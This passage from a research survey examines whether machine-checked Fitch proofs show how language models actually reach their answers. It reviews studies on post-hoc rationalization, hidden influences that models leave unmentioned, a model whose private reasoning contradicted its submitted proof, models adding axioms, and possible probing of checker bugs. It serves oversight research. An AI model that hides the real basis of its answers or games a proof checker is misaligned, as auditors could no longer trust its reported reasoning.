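The usual way around these limits is to let the model search in ordinary language and then write a separate proof for the checker. PRoSFI, the training method described earlier, works this way. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROOF-R1, which takes the same approach but is stricter than PRoSFI. Later steps can rely only on conclusions that have passed the solver's test, and a step earns full credit only if it fits the rule it cites.

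PROOF-R1 can also separate the proof from leftover steps. A program starts at the answer and follows the dependencies backwards, marking everything it reaches. During training, unmarked steps earn no credit when the answer is right.

A Fitch checker could do the same. In the party example, line 13 cites lines 4 and 12, line 12 cites the subproof 7–11, and that subproof uses lines 1 to 3. A program following these citations back from line 13 never reaches lines 5 and 6. It could accept the proof of line 13, which is sound without them, while keeping the abandoned branch on record and reporting the mistake on line 6 separately.

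PROOF-R1 couldn't handle this example as written because, by its published definition, a conclusion counts as verified only if it follows from the premises and earlier verified conclusions. "Cara comes" doesn't follow from these, so the model would have to repeat "if Cara comes" in each step, as in PRoSFI's records.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) suggests a similar approach for ordinary prose as a possible extension of its method, but doesn't test it. The extension would treat reasoning as a graph in which a later step can delete earlier ones, and would judge only the steps that remain. It would be hard to decide how much a "wait" deletes. In the party trace it deletes one sentence, but it could equally delete everything since the last change of plan.

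When the search is split from the proof, nobody checks the search. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, because a valid proof is valid however the model found it, but it matters more to someone who wants to know how far to trust the model on the next problem. A model that often mistakes "if A then B" for "if B then A" and usually catches the error can produce the same proofs as a model that never makes it. The search may also contain the only sign that a model looked for a bug in the checker. If the model fails to find a proof, there is only the search to examine.

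The record of the search for a proof is also lost in fully formal work. *ProofCoder* (2026) shows that AI agents proving software correct delete parts of proofs that the proof assistant had already accepted. Those parts often include decisions such as which lemma to use or how to split into cases. An agent that reasoned about a failure before acting deleted far less, but it made more of its decisions in text that no checker verifies.

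Storing a summary of the failures would keep some of this information. The agent in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) has a "failure memory", which lists the paths and lemmas it has abandoned and why. The list is meant to stop the agent from trying them again, but a similar list attached to a Fitch proof would also help an auditor. The reasons come from a language model and may be wrong, but in propositional logic a solver could test some of them, such as a claim that an abandoned goal doesn't follow from the premises.

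## Whether a checked proof shows how the model reached its answer

When a model searches in prose and then writes a proof, the two texts may have nothing in common except their conclusion. It is still tempting to read a proof that passes as a record of the model's thinking. Anyone who does so is making three claims:

- **Validity:** each step follows from the lines it cites.
- **Causation:** the written steps led to the answer, so changing them would have changed it.
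- **Completeness:** the text leaves out nothing else that influenced the answer.

A proof checker tests only whether a proof is valid, though researchers sometimes call that "faithfulness" too. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a "proof-faithfulness audit" of a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. Of its correct attempts at new problems, 96.5% derived the answer explicitly, and in 89.4% the earlier statements implied it. But a model that guessed the answer and then found a sound argument for it would score just as well.

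### A valid proof of an answer already chosen

The party puzzle from the previous section asks whether Ann is coming. Suppose that the prompt also mentions that a professor thinks she is, and that this remark alone settles the model's answer. Asked for a proof, the model writes:

```
1 | A ∨ C        premise
2 | C → A        premise
  |-------
3 |  | A         assumption
  |  |----
4 |  | A         repetition, 3
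  |
5 |  | C         assumption
  |  |----
6 |  | A         modus ponens, 2, 5
7 | A            cases, 1, 3–4, 5–6
```

The proof is valid, but it didn't cause the answer. It leaves out the professor's opinion because an opinion isn't a premise of the puzzle and no rule of inference allows a step to rest on one. A model that had worked the puzzle out from scratch could have written the same seven lines.

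The checker does restrict this kind of rationalization. If the professor had said that Ann wasn't coming, the model could have defended that answer in plausible prose, but no valid proof of it exists.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer that a model settles on before writing its reasoning a "pre-committed answer". Kim and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation in part of their study by giving models each logic problem twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. On a dataset with equal shares of true, false and undecidable conclusions, an honest prover should fail about two thirds of the time in each direction. GPT-5 reported failure in 66% of cases when told to prove the conclusion true and 72% when told to prove it false. About nine in ten of the proofs it produced agreed with the dataset's label. GPT-5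 could therefore prove an assigned answer fairly reliably, and a finished proof does not show whether the model or the researcher chose the answer.

A model's hidden reasoning can even contradict its proof. In the "design by Max" case described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 concluded in its reasoning that the answer was uncertain, then answered "true" and supplied a proof that Lean accepted.

### Influences that models don't mention

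Researchers test whether a reasoning trace is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in a 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of such cases. *Lie to Me* repeated the test and got 74.8%. It lists more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a judge that accepted a broader range of acknowledgements as possible reasons for the difference. Both studies found frequent omissions, but the rate depends on the details of the test.

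Whether an auditor can detect what influenced a model's answer also depends on which text they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its hidden working but not in its presented answer, and in another 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. A Fitch proof written for a checker is part of the presented answer, so an auditor who reads only the proof would miss most of these influences.

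A model that doesn't mention a hint may still be using its written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that hint tests classify as unfaithful, replaces all the reasoning with three dots and has the model answer again. If the answer changes, the study counts the reasoning as faithful. By that standard, reasoning can help cause an answer without naming everything that influenced it.

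Checking validity does help with one kind of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model uses an illogical shortcut to reach its answer and presents it as a normal step. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models to review their own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of its solutions where people had confirmed such a shortcut. The paper interprets this as evidence that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But Claude also raised false alarms on 40 of its 56 other solutions, which weakens this evidence. A Fitch checker would reject such a shortcut whether or not the model knew it was illogical.

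### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The standard tests of causation come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Lanham, Chen and colleagues took explanations, typically about four sentences long, from a 175-billion-parameter model and changed them in several ways. In one test, they cut the explanation off early and asked for the answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue.

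One question gave the share of people who owned a television and the share of those owners who had at least four. The model correctly multiplied 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The written step had clearly influenced its answer.

The results varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, mostly because the model could already answer them. On a set of logic questions, reasoning had the second-largest influence on the answers, yet accuracy rose only from 42% to 43%.

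In one further test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. In another, rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit didn't depend on exact phrasing. On most tasks, larger models relied less on the reasoning they wrote.

Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the model could still accurately describe how it reached that answer. Their tests would show that the description had no effect on the answer, but not that the description was false.

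*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cut traces at steps it had classified as confabulated and at matched steps from the same traces. Cutting at the confabulated steps left the answer's correctness unchanged or improved it more often than cutting at the matched steps did. The paper concludes that many confabulated steps come after the model has committed to an answer.

### Edits with a known consequence

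If editing a proof step changes the model's answer, the model may have used that step, or the edit may have confused it. A better test uses an edit that implies a particular new answer and checks whether the model gives that answer.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate record into the answer, such as adding up the marks on a grading sheet. They edited records that 12 models had written and asked for the answer again. Before the edit, the models' answers often agreed with their records. On three of the four benchmarks, the share of cases that agreed both before and after the edit was 18 to 23 percentage points lower than the share that agreed before it.

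In the benchmark closest to proof-writing, models wrote a step-by-step record of a short computer program running. Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, gave an output that matched its record 74% of the time, but its outputs matched the record both before and after it was edited only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the output from the program and ignore the record.

Catching errors can't explain the whole gap. Many of the edits introduced mistakes, which a model could sensibly reject, but models generally followed those edits more often than edits that corrected a mistake. The researchers switched off Qwen's separate reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length. The results do show that a structured record can agree with an answer that doesn't depend on it.

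Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, instead changed the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes. They ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a problem that required a chain of lookups among invented facts, and on a variant in which one step had a different result. They then copied the activations at the words stating that step from the variant run into the same step of the original run. The visible text stayed the same.

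The test succeeded only if the final answer changed to the one the variant implied. This happened in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the copied activations went to a random position. Editing the visible text instead changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. For an even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of the internal test fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

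The paper concludes that text editing overstates how much written steps matter. That may be partly true, but some of the gap probably comes from the internal method, which changed the answer only 83% of the time when applied to the original fact in the problem. Either way, most of the stronger model's written steps affected its answer. The problems were artificial, though, and looking up a fact is much simpler than choosing an assumption.

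### Masking one step at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how single sentences affect a long trace. They studied 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

"Thought Anchors" measured how much each sentence in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. The model continued 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times with a replacement it wrote itself. The comparison of final answers included only replacements that differed in meaning from the original sentence. Plans and expressions of doubt affected the answers more than recalled facts or calculations did.

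In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it planned to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. A Fitch proof would leave out this plan even though it had this effect.

A second method masks a sentence so that the model can't attend to it while producing later text. Bogdan and colleagues then measure how much the probabilities of the later words change. This should capture direct effects between sentences, while resampling also captures indirect ones. The two measures correlated at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider that substantial because the measures differ and resampling is noisy. They acknowledge that masking puts the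 model in an unfamiliar situation, and that a later sentence may have several sufficient causes.

*ReasoningFlow* tested whether masking effects match the links a reader would see in the text. On competition mathematics traces from QwQ-32B, the masking scores predicted those links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones just before it. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from how close the steps were to each other in the trace.

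This is evidence against using masking scores to confirm that a model relied on the steps it appears to use, but it doesn't show that the stated links are false. A language model annotated most of the links, with the error rate described earlier, and they include plans and doubts as well as inferences. Masking could also miss a real dependence when a trace repeats a step. If a trace states "n is odd" three times, the model can still use two copies after one is masked.

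A newer method may give better scores. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduce AttriCoT, which removes one part of the prompt or trace at a time and records how the probability of each later step changes. It then fits a linear model:

log P(step t) ≈ γₜ + the sum of the importance scores of the earlier parts still present

Here P is the probability of the step the model wrote, and γₜ is the baseline for that step. AttriCoT needs roughly one pass through the model for each part, which takes much less computation than resampling. In tests on four reasoning models, its scores predicted the effects of disturbing a trace better than masking scores did, by up to 15–30% on school arithmetic. AttriCoT therefore gives a better account of which parts of the text affect which others, but showing whether those effects follow the logic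 would still require a comparison like the one in *ReasoningFlow*.

### Typed traces as certificates

Perrier makes a much stronger claim for Typed Chain-of-Thought, the system that checks short arithmetic programs. He writes that successfully converting a chain of thought into a well-typed proof provides a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness".

The main evidence is that accepted programs were right much more often than rejected ones. This supports using the certificate to predict accuracy, but a model can reach a right answer in many ways. For example, a model that remembered the raspberry problem's answer, 187, from its training data could write 6 × 20 + 67 afterwards and still receive the certificate.

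Perrier also compared the programs with the model's reasoning in ordinary language. They matched fully in 43% of certified runs, mostly in another 38%, and had significant structural differences in the remaining 19%. Perrier says the method filters out weakly matched traces, but the paper's figures count that 19% among the certified runs. The comparison is between two texts by the model and doesn't test whether either one produced the answer.

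The paper concedes that the traces in its experiments aren't "necessarily causally driving the underlying model". Checking a trace is therefore a limited test of validity and doesn't establish how the model reached its answer.

A direct test would be to change 20 to 21 in the model's program and let the model finish. If the answer changed from 187 to 193, the written number influenced it. A developer could also have ordinary software calculate the answer from the program, so that the answer would depend on the written steps by design. Somov and colleagues found that handing the last step to a tool this way largely removed the gap in their experiments, though doing so wouldn't explain why the model wrote those steps.

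### When the model's route doesn't matter

A mathematician may reasonably not care how the model found a proof, since that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid. The Lean proofs that came with OpenAI's mathematics papers, for example, can establish their formal theorems even if they don't faithfully show how the model reached them.

This reply applies only to claims that come with a proof. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5 choose its own answers, it answered "uncertain" on 43% of the problems in one dataset. Lean doesn't certify that no proof exists, so a reader has to trust the model's judgement on those answers or check them another way.

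The reply also doesn't help someone who treats valid proofs as evidence that the model can be trusted on problems no program will check. A model that follows the professor's hints and finds proofs afterwards will pass the check whenever the professor is right. On an unchecked problem where the professor is wrong, it may give the wrong answer with a convincing explanation.

Failed attempts can be more informative than finished proofs. GPT-5 tended to add the axioms described earlier after failed attempts. On problems where it added an axiom in only some runs, the runs with an added axiom averaged 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one. An auditor who saw only the final file would miss this pattern.

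### Changing one assumption

Fitch's layout would allow a more precise test of causation, because it shows which lines should respond to an edit. No published study seems to have edited the assumption of a subproof for this purpose. The experiment could use a proof like this:

```
 1 | P → Q             premise
 2 | S → ¬Q            premise
 3 | T → U             premise
 4 | T                 premise
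   |-------
 5 |  | P              assumption
   |  |----
 6 |  | Q              modus ponens, 1, 5
 7 |  | U              modus ponens, 3, 4
 8 |  | Q ∧ U          and, 6, 7
 9 | P → (Q ∧ U)       conditional derivation, 5–8
10 | U                 modus ponens, 3, 4
```

The researcher stops the model after line 5, replaces P with S, and lets it continue. The correct continuation is:

| Line | With P | With S | Should it change? |
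|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Q | ¬Q | yes |
| 7 | U | U | no |
| 8 | Q ∧ U | ¬Q ∧ U | yes |
| 9 | P → (Q ∧ U) | S → (¬Q ∧ U) | yes |
| 10 | U | U | no |

A program can find the lines that could change by following the citations forward from line 5. These include line 9, which is outside the assumption's scope but cites the whole subproof. Line 7 is not among them because it doesn't use the assumption, even though it is in scope.

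The task has to ask what follows from the supposition on line 5, without naming P. Otherwise, a competent model would see that S doesn't help and drop it. The model should also continue the proof several times from the unedited line, because its proofs may vary even without the edit.

*Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) shows how to choose edits that are certain to change the correct answer. Its problems link categories through sentences such as "Every u is a v". A program looks for a sentence that every derivation of the correct answer uses, changes it and confirms that the correct answer changes. It does not use the model's predictions to choose the edits. For the Fitch experiment, a solver could confirm that P leads to Q and S leads to ¬Q.

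If the model still wrote Q on line 6, the checker would reject the step, and the researcher would have evidence that Q didn't come from the written assumption. If the model stopped deriving U on line 10, the edit would have affected a line that shouldn't depend on it. If every line changed as expected, that would be evidence that the written assumption caused the later steps, but the model could still have chosen its original answer before writing line 1. To test that, the researcher could add a hint like the professor's and see whether the final answer follows the hint or the edited proof.

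A masking experiment could separate the effect of logical dependence from the effect of distance, which the comparison in *ReasoningFlow* couldn't do. In one proof, a line would cite an assumption made 50 lines earlier in the same subproof. In another, the subproof would close after two lines, and the next line would not depend on it. If the model follows the logic, masking the assumption should affect the distant line more than the nearby one.
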